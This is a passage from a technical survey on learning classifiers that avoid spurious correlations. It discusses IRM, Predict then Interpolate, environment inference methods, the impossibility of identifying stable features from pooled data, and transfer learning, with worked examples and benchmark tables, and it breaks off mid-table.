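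In the two-feature example, a representation that keeps only x₂ fails this condition. When x₂ is 1, the label is 1 with probability 1.00 in environment 1 and 0.90 in environment 2, so the two environments need different last layers. Keeping both features fails for the same reason. A representation that keeps only x₁ meets the condition, because when x₁ is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.80 in both environments. A representation that discards both features also meets it, because the label is 1 with probability 0.50 in both environments, but its loss is higher, so IRM selects the representation that keeps only x₁.

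The exact problem is hard to solve, because checking a single representation means finding the best last layer in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty. In their practical version, Φ(x) is the prediction score itself, and the last layer is just a number w with the fixed value 1:

minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

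If the slope is not zero, scaling all the scores slightly up or down would reduce the loss in that environment, so w = 1 is not optimal there. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

The condition is easy to check with squared error, because the slope is zero when the average of Φ² equals the average of Φ·y. With features and labels coded as −1 and +1, Φ = c·x₂ requires c = 1.0 in environment 1 and c = 0.8 in environment 2, so no nonzero c works in both. For Φ = c·x₁, c = 0.6 works in both.

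To test IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green. They labelled each image by whether its digit was below five, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% of the test images. ERM classified 17.1% of the test images correctly and IRM 66.9%. A network trained on grey images scored 73.0%, and no classifier that ignores colour could average more than 75%.

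### Where IRM breaks down

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that the practical version can accept a predictor that the exact version would reject. In their example, x₁ agrees with the label 90% of the time, and x₂ agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. Write Φ = a·x₁ + b·x₂, and let r be the average of x₂·y, which is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. The slope is zero when

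a² + b² − 0.8a + r·b·(1.6a − 1) = 0.

Only the term with r depends on the environment, and it disappears if a = 0.625. The equation then holds for b = 0.33, whatever the value of r. This predictor uses the unstable feature and still passes the test in every possible environment, so collecting more environments of this kind would not rule it out. It also has a lower training loss than the predictor that uses x₁ alone, so practical IRM selects it. The table gives the losses (half the squared error), including those in a test environment where x₂ agrees with the label 10% of the time.

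| Method | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM, very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Because x₁ is the stronger feature, all three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers, so the damage here is to confidence, not accuracy. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on a coloured-digit version of the example, practical IRM and ERM had about the same test loss. Repeating the algebra for other values shows that the extra solution exists only if x₁ agrees with the label more than about 85% of the time, so it does not arise in the original two-feature example, where they agree 80% of the time.

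Even the exact version of IRM can fail when there are too few environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove that when the input is a linear mixture of stable and unstable features, IRM finds the right predictor only if there are more environments than unstable dimensions. Otherwise, several unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose grass is a strong clue to cows in one country and a weak one in another, while the reverse is true of blue sky. Each clue is visibly unstable, but their sum may be equally good in both countries. IRM would then use the sum, because it lowers the training loss and passes the invariance test, but both clues could fail in a third country. Photographs have many properties that could vary in this way, and few data sets come with that many environments.

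For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features on inputs close to the training data and all the features elsewhere. Its IRM penalty is close to zero, and telling it apart from the right predictor would take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of unstable dimensions. In an environment far enough from the training ones, almost no inputs are close to the training data, so the predictor behaves like ERM. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well on the IRM objective, but not that gradient descent would find it.

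Bao and colleagues point to a simpler way to satisfy IRM's requirement. A flexible network can use any features to compute a representation that encodes the training label. The same last layer is then optimal in every environment, so IRM does not favor the stable features. Group DRO has the same problem when a large network fits all its training data.

### Tuning, and the replies to the criticism

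IRM's performance depends heavily on λ, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. They point out that Arjovsky and colleagues selected the IRM settings for the coloured digits using accuracy in both the training and test environments. This isn't possible in a real application, where nobody has labelled data from the unknown future environment.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Their test suite, DomainBed, compares nine algorithms under three such rules. Tuned ERM tied with the specialised methods in those tests, which is a good reason not to expect IRM to help by default. The tie is weaker evidence about data like the coloured digits, where the correlation reverses, because, according to Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, most popular benchmarks contain no such harmful shift.

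Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged that their guarantee covers only linear models and needs many environments, and that they could not prove a nonlinear counterpart. In their experiments, however, two environments were often enough. Kamath and colleagues partly support this finding. In their family of two-feature examples, any two distinct environments are enough for the exact version of IRM, and the problems come from the practical approximation to it.

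Later papers tried to repair IRM. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) takes a causal approach to the nonlinear case. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a different invariance condition, MRI, and compares it with IRM on two versions of the coloured digits. With one training procedure, IRM had a test loss of 0.69 on both versions, the same as a model that always gives each class a probability of 0.5. With a better procedure, IRM had losses of 0.69 and 0.47 and MRI had 0.64 and 0.29, against 0.58 and 0.24 for an oracle. IRM's poor record therefore comes partly from optimisation, but the better procedure did not close its gap to the oracle. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extends IRM to learning without labels. These papers do not show that IRM now reliably beats well-tuned ERM.

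### Predict then Interpolate

Predict then Interpolate, the method of Bao and colleagues, also starts from environments, but uses them to create groups for group DRO. It has three steps:

1. Train a separate classifier fᵢ on each environment i.
2. Apply fᵢ to every other environment and split the examples there into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
3. Train the final classifier with group DRO, using these parts as the groups.

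The classifiers from step 1 are meant to be flawed. If an unstable feature is more strongly correlated with the label in environment 1 than in environment 2, f₁ relies on it too much and makes mistakes on the examples in environment 2 where it is misleading. The method uses those mistakes in place of the missing group labels.

In the two-feature example, x₂ equals the label in environment 1, so f₁ uses x₂ as its prediction. The table shows how f₁ classifies 1,000 examples from environment 2.

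| Part of environment 2 | Examples | x₁ agrees with the label | x₂ agrees with the label | Correlation of x₂ with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 900 | 720 (80%) | 900 (100%) | +1 |
| Mistakes | 100 | 80 (80%) | 0 (0%) | −1 |
| Both parts, weighted equally | | 80% | 50% | 0 |

Weighting the parts equally means counting each mistake nine times as much as each correct prediction. The two correlations then cancel, and x₂ carries no information about the label, while x₁ is as useful as before. Nobody has to know the right weights in advance, because group DRO guards against every mix of the parts, including this one. The classifier that uses only x₁ has a loss of 0.50 in both parts, and any use of x₂ would raise the loss in at least one of them. (Splitting environment 1 with f₂ changes nothing here. f₂ also predicts x₂, which is always right in environment 1, so it only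 adds another part with a correlation of +1.)

Bao and colleagues prove that the sign flips in this way more generally if the labels are balanced, the stable and unstable features are independent given the label, and the overall frequency of the unstable feature is the same in every environment. Without the independence assumption, they can only bound the correlation among the mistakes. Even when the correlation flips, group DRO minimises an upper bound on the loss under the ideal mix, and minimising that bound does not always make the classifier ignore the unstable feature.

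The proof also treats each prediction as a random draw from the classifier's probabilities. A classifier that always outputs the more likely label can produce very different groups. In the example where practical IRM fails, x₁ is right 90% of the time in both environments, while x₂ is right 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Both environment classifiers now predict x₁, so their mistakes are the examples where x₁ is wrong. Splitting the data by these mistakes makes x₁ look like the feature whose correlation reverses, so group DRO on the parts uses only x₂. In an environment where x₂ agrees with the label 10% of the time, the final classifier would be right 10% of the time and ERM 90%. The method therefore works best when the unstable feature predicts the label better than the stable one, or when the labels have so little noise that a good stable feature is almost never wrong.

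### How large the gains over IRM were

Bao and colleagues report that their method beat IRM by 23.85 percentage points on synthetic environments and by 12.41 on natural ones. For the synthetic tests, the researchers added an unstable feature to the data. One test used a ten-class version of the coloured digits. The other three used beer reviews, and the task was to predict whether the reviewer liked the look, aroma or palate (the feel in the mouth). Each review received an artificial word that agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The digits' colours agreed with their labels at the same rates.

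The table gives accuracy in the test environment. All settings were chosen on validation data from the training environments, except in the column for IRM with test-environment tuning.

| Task | ERM | Group DRO on environments and labels | IRM | IRM, tuned on test environment | Predict then Interpolate | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 14.25% | 21.06% | 13.13% | 45.41% | 69.68% | 71.60% |
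| Beer, look | 60.96% | 62.75% | 63.31% | 65.83% | 70.66% | 73.51% |
| Beer, aroma | 51.99% | 53.39% | 53.25% | 60.25% | 67.35% | 69.99% |
| Beer, palate | 46.69% | 46.35% | 44.09% | 66.45% | 61.51% | 66.33% |

The 23.85-point gain over IRM is an average across these four tasks, and the digits account for more than half of it. The average gain on the beer reviews is about 13 points. When both methods were tuned on the test environment, the average gain across all four tasks fell to about 15 points, so much of the 23.85 points reflects IRM's need for test data in tuning. This weakness appeared even though Bao and colleagues searched 21 times as many settings for IRM as for their own method. Group DRO on the environments stayed close to ERM on the beer reviews and gained only seven points on the digits, as the two-feature example would suggest.

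The correlation between the added feature and the label also reversed among the mistakes, as intended. In the beer reviews, the artificial word had correlations of 0.80 and 0.60 with the label in the two training environments, but between −0.80 and −0.93 among the mistakes. For the digits, the correlation among the mistakes was only −0.10, but that was still enough for the classifier to get within two points of the oracle. But in all four tasks, the added feature was a stronger clue to the label than anything the oracle could find in the rest of the input, so the tests did not cover the case where the stable feature is the stronger one.

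For the natural environments, Bao and colleagues split existing data by a known attribute and checked whether the classifier became robust to other attributes. The celebrity faces were labelled by hair colour and split by gender. The medical abstracts were labelled by whether they help to estimate cancer risk for carriers of gene mutations, and split by whether they concern breast cancer. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy for the known attribute and for each of the others, such as wearing a hat or the presence of another disease, and averaged the results.

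| Data | ERM | Group DRO on environments and labels | IRM | Predict then Interpolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 54.80% | 67.34% | 57.86% | 74.15% |
| Celebrity faces | 60.06% | 84.25% | 78.51% | 87.04% |

The 12.41 points are the average of the two gains over IRM. Group DRO does better than IRM here, so the gains over it are smaller, at 6.8 points for the abstracts and 2.8 for the faces. Group DRO also does much better than in the synthetic tests, partly because 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so grouping by gender and label already separates out a rare group. Some individual scores are noisy. For kidney cancer, every method scored 16.67%, 33.33% or 50%, which is what a worst group of only six abstracts would produce.

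Predict then Interpolate still depends on a difference between environments. Bao and colleagues trained it on 45 pairs of beer-review environments in which the artificial word agreed with the label between 80% and 89% of the time. Accuracy rose as the gap between the two environments widened.

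## What input-label pairs alone cannot reveal

Group DRO, IRM and Predict then Interpolate rely on group labels or environment records, which a target data set usually lacks even if its examples came from several environments. Several methods try to recover this missing information from the inputs and labels alone. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that no method can do this for every data set, because two processes with different stable features can produce the same pooled data.

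### One data set, two explanations

The example can be read as a set of pictures of digits that vary in shape and colour. Shape, colour and the label each have two possible values, and half the pictures come from each of two environments.

Suppose first that shape is the stable feature. It agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues used these rates for their coloured digits. Now suppose that colour is stable and agrees with the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. In both cases shape and colour are independent given the label, so we can multiply the rates to fill in the table.

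| | Shape stable, environment 1 | Shape stable, environment 2 | Colour stable, environment 1 | Colour stable, environment 2 | Pooled, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree with the label | 60.0% | 67.5% | 68.0% | 59.5% | 63.75% |
| Only shape agrees | 15.0% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% | 11.25% |
| Only colour agrees | 20.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% | 25.5% | 21.25% |
| Neither agrees | 5.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 3.75% |

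The pooled figures match because the average rates are the same in both cases, 75% for shape and 85% for colour. The four products are 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375, 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125, 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 and 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375.

A training method that receives only the pooled pictures will learn the same classifier whether shape or colour is the stable feature, however many pictures there are. A classifier that follows shape is right 75% of the time if shape is stable. But if colour is stable, shape might agree with the label only 10% of the time in some new environment, and accuracy there would be 10%. A classifier that follows colour has the same problem if shape is the stable feature. Environment labels make it easy to tell which feature is stable, because one can check whether shape's or colour's agreement with the label changes between environments.

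The general theorem says that almost any pooled data set has a second explanation of this kind, in which at least one unstable feature has become stable. The proof relies on the fact that a joint distribution can be generated in any order. Write C for the stable features and Z for the unstable ones. Then

P(Z) · P(y | Z) · P(C | y, Z) = P(C, Z, y).

The left-hand side describes a process that draws the unstable features first, then a label that depends only on them, and then the formerly stable features. For the digits, the process picks a colour, assigns a label that matches the colour 85% of the time, and then draws a shape that matches the label 75% of the time. Colour now determines the label up to some noise, and the link between label and shape can vary. When there are several stable features, the proof needs to make only one of them unstable.

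The theorem shows that no method can find the stable features in every pooled data set, no matter how much data or computing power it has. A method can still succeed on particular data sets. For example, one that always selects shape will do well wherever shape is stable. The pairs also show which features predict the label and how strongly, so they can narrow the choice to shape and colour even if they cannot show which of the two is stable.

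The theorem matters less when the labels have no noise, because a feature that agrees with the label in every pooled example, as the bird does in Waterbirds, must also agree with it in every environment in the pool.

### What the automatic methods assume

Methods that work without environments or group labels in training get around the theorem by assuming something about which features are unstable. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, introduced one such method, EIIL, which has three steps:

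1. Take a reference classifier, usually one trained with ERM.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to each of two imagined environments, and adjust these probabilities to make the reference classifier's IRM penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new classifier on the inferred environments with IRM or group DRO.

Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference classifier uses only the unstable feature, the best split puts the examples where that feature agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other, so the feature's correlation with the label is +1 in the first and −1 in the second. Real environments seldom differ this much, and in the paper's experiments on the coloured digits, EIIL did better than IRM with the original environments. The guarantee doesn't hold if the reference classifier uses a mixture of features. The split can still help in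 that case, as it did on Waterbirds, but it may not.

On the pooled digits, ERM relies on colour, because colour is right in about 65% of the pictures where colour and shape indicate different labels. EIIL therefore separates the 85% of pictures whose colour agrees with the label from the other 15%. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both groups, so IRM keeps shape and drops colour. This is correct only if the stable feature is shape rather than colour.

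Just Train Twice (JTT) is a simpler method. As Li, Liu and Hu (2023) describe it in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, JTT trains a classifier with ERM for a few passes over the data, then trains a second classifier on the same data with extra copies of the examples the first one got wrong. In the pooled digits, those examples are the pictures with misleading colours, and counting each of them between five and six times would remove the correlation between colour and label. JTT relies on ERM learning the unstable feature first, so that the early mistakes are mostly examples where that feature is misleading. The results are sensitive to the number of passes in the first stage, since a large network will eventually fit those examples too.

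LfF (learning from failure) makes a similar assumption, that the unstable feature is the easier one to learn and that the hard examples are those where it points to the wrong label. It trains two networks at the same time. The first uses a loss designed for noisy labels, so it treats exceptions to the main pattern much like labelling errors. The second gives more weight to the examples that are relatively hard for the first.

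GEORGE finds groups by clustering the training examples in a network's representation, rather than by using mistakes. It then trains on those groups with a distributionally robust objective like that of group DRO. The assumption is that the unstable feature separates the clusters. GEORGE would learn to use shape if the pooled digits clustered by colour, and colour if they clustered by shape. If there were a separate cluster for every combination of label, shape and colour, pictures with the same shape and colour would be split into two groups, one for each label. No classifier could then have a lower worst-group loss than one that always gives both labels a probability of 50%.

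More recent methods make other assumptions. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Dynamic Knowledge Transfer* (2025) assumes that the most likely wrong class is the one with the spurious link. If a network tends to mistake dark pigeons for crows, the method shifts the internal features of pigeons towards those of crows during training, so that dark feathers become a weaker clue. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses the model's uncertainty to detect where the model relies on the wrong features.

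A classifier's uncertainty can be a poor guide to which examples to label. In *Active Learning of Robust Models*, Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) trained a maximum-margin classifier on simulated data with a strong spurious correlation. The classifier was confidently wrong across a large region with few training examples. Requesting new labels only where it was uncertain would have mostly yielded examples it already classified correctly.

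### A test with the roles reversed

Lin and colleagues built a second set of coloured digits, in which colour is stable and shape is not, to see what happens when the assumption fails. In each data set's test environment, the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The oracle in the table is a model trained on the stable feature alone.

| Method | Shape stable: training | Shape stable: test | Colour stable: training | Colour stable: test |
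|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| LfF | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| IRM with true environments | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| Oracle | 75.2% | 72.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

ERM, EIIL and LfF each had nearly the same training accuracy on both data sets, as expected if the pooled data are the same. Their test accuracy depended on which feature was stable. EIIL came close to the 75% and 10% that a classifier using only shape would achieve, while ERM was closer to the 10% and 85% of one using only colour. Averaged over the two data sets, the three methods without environments scored between 42% and 48%, and IRM scored 76%.

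Colour is the right feature for telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, while their shape depends on which variety a farm grows. For reading digits, we would normally want a classifier to use shape and ignore colour. An algorithm that receives only the pixels and labels cannot determine which of these tasks its own more closely resembles.

### Do the assumptions hold in practice?

The best reply to the theorem is that real data are not chosen by an adversary. The experiments in *Beyond Distribution Shift* suggested that an unstable feature does the most damage when it is easy to learn. A network that has learned the wrong feature has therefore probably learned an easy one, so it is reasonable to look for that feature in the network's early mistakes.

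This reply assumes that an easy feature is unstable, which need not be true. If the easiest feature is the stable one, EIIL, JTT and LfF all discourage the model from using it. Lin and colleagues show how much this matters with data simulated over a period of time. A stable feature matched the label at the same rate throughout, while an unstable feature matched it 99.9% of the time in the first half and less often in the second. The table gives accuracy in the worst of four test environments.

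| Stable feature matches | Unstable feature matches, on average | ERM | EIIL | IRM with true environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 83.3% |
| 90% | 95% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 76.5% |
| 80% | 85% | 25.8% | 49.2% | 75.7% |
| 80% | 90% | 15.1% | 56.4% | 73.4% |
| 80% | 95% | 7.6% | 59.4% | 65.3% |

EIIL did better than ERM in every row except the first, where it was 40 points worse. That was the only row where the stable feature was clearly the stronger predictor. EIIL is therefore most useful when ERM fails badly, but someone with only the pooled data cannot tell whether ERM is failing.

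The same problem arises when choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. Many methods that train without group labels still use them for these choices. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists JTT and EIIL among these methods, and GEORGE among the few that need no group labels at all. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* compares methods by selecting the model with the best worst-group accuracy for each, even if the method trained without group labels. According to Li and colleagues, earlier studies found that selecting by average validation accuracy instead lowers worst-group test accuracy by 10 to 25 points.

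A fair test of the reply must therefore also exclude group labels from model selection. Li and colleagues propose choosing the model whose accuracy differs least between classes, which requires only ordinary labels. They use this rule with JTT and their own method, BAM. BAM gives each training example an adjustable number that helps to fit its label. This makes the first network less likely to learn the exceptions, so its mistakes identify them better.

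*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called uLA. It first fits a linear classifier to a frozen representation, ideally one learned without labels, and uses the classifier's predictions as a stand-in for the unstable feature. While training the final network, uLA adds a term to the network's output that accounts for how often each label occurs with each of these predictions, so the network has to learn only what the stand-in does not already explain. uLA drops this term at test time. To select a model, it measures accuracy separately for each combination of true label and stand-in prediction.

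The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for methods that use no group labels before testing. The first three results come from *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024).

| Method | How the researchers chose the model | Worst-group accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Average accuracy | 66.4% | Zheng and colleagues |
| LfF | Average accuracy | 44.1% | Zheng and colleagues |
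| JTT | Average accuracy | 62.5% | Zheng and colleagues |
| JTT | Smallest difference between classes | 87.1% | Li and colleagues |
| BAM | Smallest difference between classes | 89.1% | Li and colleagues |
| uLA | Worst accuracy over inferred groups | 86.1% | Tsirigotis and colleagues |

The best of these results are within a few points of group DRO, which uses all the group labels and reaches 89% to 91%, so the reply holds up well for Waterbirds. The two JTT results differ by nearly 25 points, which suggests that the selection rule can matter as much as the training method, although the two experiments may also have differed in other ways.

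Waterbirds is a favourable case, though. The labels have no noise, the background is easy to learn, and the validation images are balanced, which helps researchers select a model even without using the group labels. The gains were smaller on the sentence-contradiction task, where worst-group accuracy without group labels was 70.8% for BAM and 66.5% for JTT, compared with 67.9% for ERM and 76.6% for group DRO.

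The class-difference rule can also miss differences in accuracy between groups. Li and colleagues prove that if all groups have similar accuracy, all classes must too, but classes can have similar accuracy even when groups do not. In the pooled digits, a classifier that uses only colour is right 85% of the time for both labels, and one that uses only shape is right 75% of the time for both. The difference between classes is zero for each classifier, so the rule cannot choose between them. However, Li and colleagues found that a smaller difference went with higher worst-group accuracy in every data set they tried, including artificial ones with varied group sizes.

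Tsirigotis and colleagues point out that most methods also depend on group information in another hidden way, because they need every group to appear in the training data. They tested this by training models to name the shape of objects in photographs of a robot arm, with each shape appearing in only some of the colours during training. With two colours per shape, a third of the test images showed familiar combinations, and ERM, JTT and group DRO all scored between 31% and 32%. Reweighting cannot help with a group that has no examples. uLA reached 59.6%, a gain the researchers attribute to pretraining. Its stand-in for the colour labels had not captured colour well, and a version with the true labels did much better.

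Results on less familiar data are mixed. Lin and colleagues trained models to predict the prices of houses built before 1950 and tested them on newer ones. EIIL's average squared error was 0.96, twice ERM's 0.48. They also trained models to classify land cover from satellite data on other continents and tested them on Africa, where EIIL did better, scoring 64.8% to ERM's 58.3%. The assumption behind EIIL apparently suited the satellite data and not the houses, but only the test labels showed this.

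### Time and place stamps

Extra information can show which of the two explanations of the pooled data is right, if the explanations differ in what they predict about it. Lin and colleagues show that a full record of environments is not necessary. Their method, ZIN, learns to sort examples into environments using only auxiliary variables, which are facts recorded alongside each example, such as the date or location of a photograph. It looks for the split on which the classifier's features are least stable and trains the classifier to do well even on that split.

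This works under two conditions:

- Once the stable features are given, the auxiliary variable adds no information about the label.
- For every unstable feature, some split based on the auxiliary variable makes the feature's relation to the label change.

Under some further assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are sufficient and necessary for ZIN to select the right features. Under the first condition, the split cannot depend freely on the labels, because a rule that could put every "yes" in one environment and every "no" in the other would make even a stable feature look unstable. EIIL violates this condition because it can assign each example separately.

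In the simulation over time, ZIN received only the time of each example and came within one point of IRM given the true environments in all six settings. With the year of construction, it had an average squared error of 0.33 on the newer houses, compared with 0.48 for ERM. On the African land-cover data, it scored 66.1% with latitude and longitude but 62.5% with climate measurements. Climate helps determine whether land is forest or grassland, so it carries information about the label and violates the first condition.

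Knowing which source each example came from can also be uninformative. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues give the example of bird photographs tagged by country. Portugal and Spain may have much the same birds in the same habitats, so comparing them shows little, while photographs from Iceland could show that the link between bird and background has changed. Their method for choosing which photographs to label therefore favours sources on which the model is uncertain on average, rather than individual photographs it is uncertain about.

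A time stamp can be enough to identify the stable feature even if it sometimes indicates the wrong environment. Suppose shape is stable in the pooled digits and the stamp identifies the right environment three times out of four. When the digits are split by stamp, colour agrees with the label 82.5% of the time in one part and 87.5% in the other, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both. If colour were the stable feature, its agreement would stay at 85% and that of shape would vary. The difference to detect is 5 points, half the difference between the true environments.

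Smaller differences between environments require more data. For one family of shifts, Zhou and colleagues show that the number of examples needed grows with 1/γ², where γ measures how much unstable features differ between environments, so halving the difference requires about four times as many examples in total. Spreading the same examples over more environments does not help in this setting unless it increases the variety among those environments. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) adds the requirement that no combination of unstable features can exactly replace a stable feature the model has left out.

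Even when the environments identify the stable features, finding them can take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct cases with as few as two environments in which an exhaustive search would succeed with a moderate amount of data. But assuming that a related search problem is hard, no efficient algorithm can solve them all. This is a worst-case result, so ordinary data may be easier.

### A second data set

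*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) introduces GIC, a method that uses a comparison data set whose group proportions differ from those in the training data. GIC trains a classifier to predict the unstable feature by looking for a property that is closely tied to the label in the training data but related to it differently in the comparison data. If the comparison data have labels, they act as a second environment and can show which feature's relation to the label is unstable.

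Han and Zou also allow comparison data without labels, but this is not enough in general. In the pooled digits, shape and colour agree with each other in 67.5% of the pictures. Suppose they agree in only 60% of a new, unlabelled set. This could be because colour's agreement with the label fell from 85% to 70%, or because colour stayed stable and shape's agreement with the label fell from 75% to about 64%. From the new pictures alone, we can tell that something changed, but not which feature became less reliable. Han and Zou also suggest resampling the training set unevenly, but this adds no new information unless something other than the inputs and labels guides the resampling.

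A small balanced sample indicates which feature to use because of how someone chose its examples. If both colours appear equally often with each label, colour no longer predicts the label, and a classifier trained on the sample has to use shape. But balancing shape instead would produce a classifier that uses colour, so whoever collects the sample must already know which feature is unstable.

### Attributes named by a vision-language model

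Spuriousness-aware meta-learning (SPUME) gets its extra information from a vision-language model. Zheng and colleagues use the model to caption every training image, then keep the nouns and adjectives, such as "ocean" or "horse", as possible attributes. They score each class-attribute pair by how much the classifier's accuracy on that class differs between images with and without the attribute.

SPUME trains on many small tasks. For each class, it picks two attributes, favouring those with high scores. It builds a simple classifier from images that have the first attribute but not the second, and tests it on images that have the second but not the first. For example, the landbirds might appear with horses in the first set and near the ocean in the second. A representation that mainly captures the background will do badly on these tasks, so training gradually shifts it towards features that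 work in both sets. To choose the final model, Zheng and colleagues average each candidate's accuracy over all combinations of class and attribute, so they need no group labels.

SPUME used captions from a model called BLIP and reached 85.7% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 66.4% for ERM. The captions accounted for only seven points of this gain. ERM reached 75.5% when it used a classifier that compares the angles between representations, and SPUME reached 78.7% with randomly constructed tasks. The scores given to attributes mattered little, since giving every attribute the same score still led to 85.1%.

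Naming an attribute does not by itself show that it is unstable. SPUME flags an attribute as suspect if only some images of a class have it and the classifier does worse on the others. This works for birds and backgrounds because every picture of a waterbird contains a waterbird. In the digits with noisy labels, no shape or colour appears in every image with a given label, so SPUME could penalise the stable feature. Zheng and colleagues note that vision-language models may describe specialised images poorly when small differences in orientation or geography matter. A pretrained model's broader knowledge of what belongs to a class can also help, but that knowledge goes beyond the input-label pairs.

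### A related task

As with the cows and the sheep, a source task with data separated by environment can supply the missing information. If colour proved unstable there and is irrelevant to the new label, the target model should use shape to classify the pooled digits. But the model has to be given this information about colour, and a source representation that merely encodes both colour and shape does not provide it.

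## Why reuse, fine-tuning and multitask training fail

Suppose the cow and camel photographs come from two countries, and someone has used them to train a classifier that does not rely on the background. An obvious next step is to start the sheep and antelope classifier from this robust model. The new classifier will usually rely on the background anyway, for reasons that fit into four premises, with Z standing for the unstable feature:

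1. The source classifier ignores Z in its predictions.
2. The source representation can still encode Z.
3. Z predicts the label in the only target data available.
4. Training on the target data rewards any feature that predicts the label.

If all four hold, the target classifier will use Z. Bao and colleagues put most weight on the second premise.

### A representation of two numbers

Suppose a source network's representation has only two numbers, shape and greenness, each either −1 or +1. A stable source classifier gives shape a positive weight and greenness a weight of zero, so greenness has no effect on the output. But removing greenness from the representation would not lower the source loss, so source training may leave it there.

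Reuse fits a new last layer to the sheep data. Suppose the two labels are equally common, greenness agrees with the label 90% of the time, and shape and greenness are independent given the label. Minimising the average logistic loss then gives a feature that agrees with the label with probability p a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). How often shape agrees with the new label depends on the tasks, since a feature that separates cows from camels may separate sheep from antelopes poorly. The table shows three cases and the accuracy of each in a new place where greenness agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

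| Shape agrees with the target label | New weight on shape | New weight on greenness | Accuracy in the new place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 2.20 | 10% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.20 | 10% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.20 | 95% |

In the first two cases, greenness has the larger weight and determines the prediction for every picture where the two features disagree. In the third case, greenness still has a large weight, but shape outweighs it, so greenness affects only the classifier's confidence. The four premises therefore imply that the target classifier uses Z, but the damage depends on how well the source model's stable features fit the new label.

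Fine-tuning can improve the shape number for sheep, but removing greenness would not lower the average loss on the sheep data. Multitask training has the same problem, because the last layer for cows can keep the weight on greenness at zero while the last layer for sheep gives it a weight of 2.20.

Multitask training can even create a new unstable feature. *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (2022) considers two tasks whose labels agree with a probability that changes from one data set to another. Suppose photographs are labelled with both animal and season, and most of the sheep happen to appear in winter, so that snow predicts sheep. Because snow also helps identify the season, training on the season task puts it in the shared representation, where the animal task can use it too.

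### Twelve transfers between related tasks

Bao and colleagues tested the three transfer methods on four data sets. They trained on every ordered pair of tasks within each data set, which gave two pairs each for the digits, medical abstracts and birds, and six for the beer reviews. The source task had two training environments, in which the unstable feature's correlation with the label differed, and the target task had one.

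| Data set | Tasks | Unstable feature | Correlation with label in target training data | Correlation in test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Name odd digits; name even digits | Colour | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| Beer reviews | Judge look; aroma; palate | Artificial word | 0.60 | −0.80 |
| Medical abstracts | Find abstracts on cancer risk in mutation carriers; on how common carriers are | Mention of breast cancer | 0.31; 0.44 | 0 |
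| Birds | Tell seabirds from landbirds; waterfowl from landbirds | Background | 0.39; 0.36 | 0 |

The target validation data had the same correlation as the target training data. Bao and colleagues used average validation accuracy to choose settings and decide when to stop training, so model selection could not reveal that a classifier relied on the unstable feature. For reuse and fine-tuning, they trained the source models with Predict then Interpolate. For multitask training, they minimised the worst loss over the parts that this method creates from the source data, together with the average loss on the target data.

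The next table compares the reused source model's accuracy on its own task with each method's accuracy on the target task. Both are measured on test data where the correlation has vanished or reversed.

| Source → target | Source accuracy | ERM on target | Reuse | Fine-tuning | Multitask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd → even digits | 70.9% | 12.3% | 14.4% | 11.2% | 11.6% |
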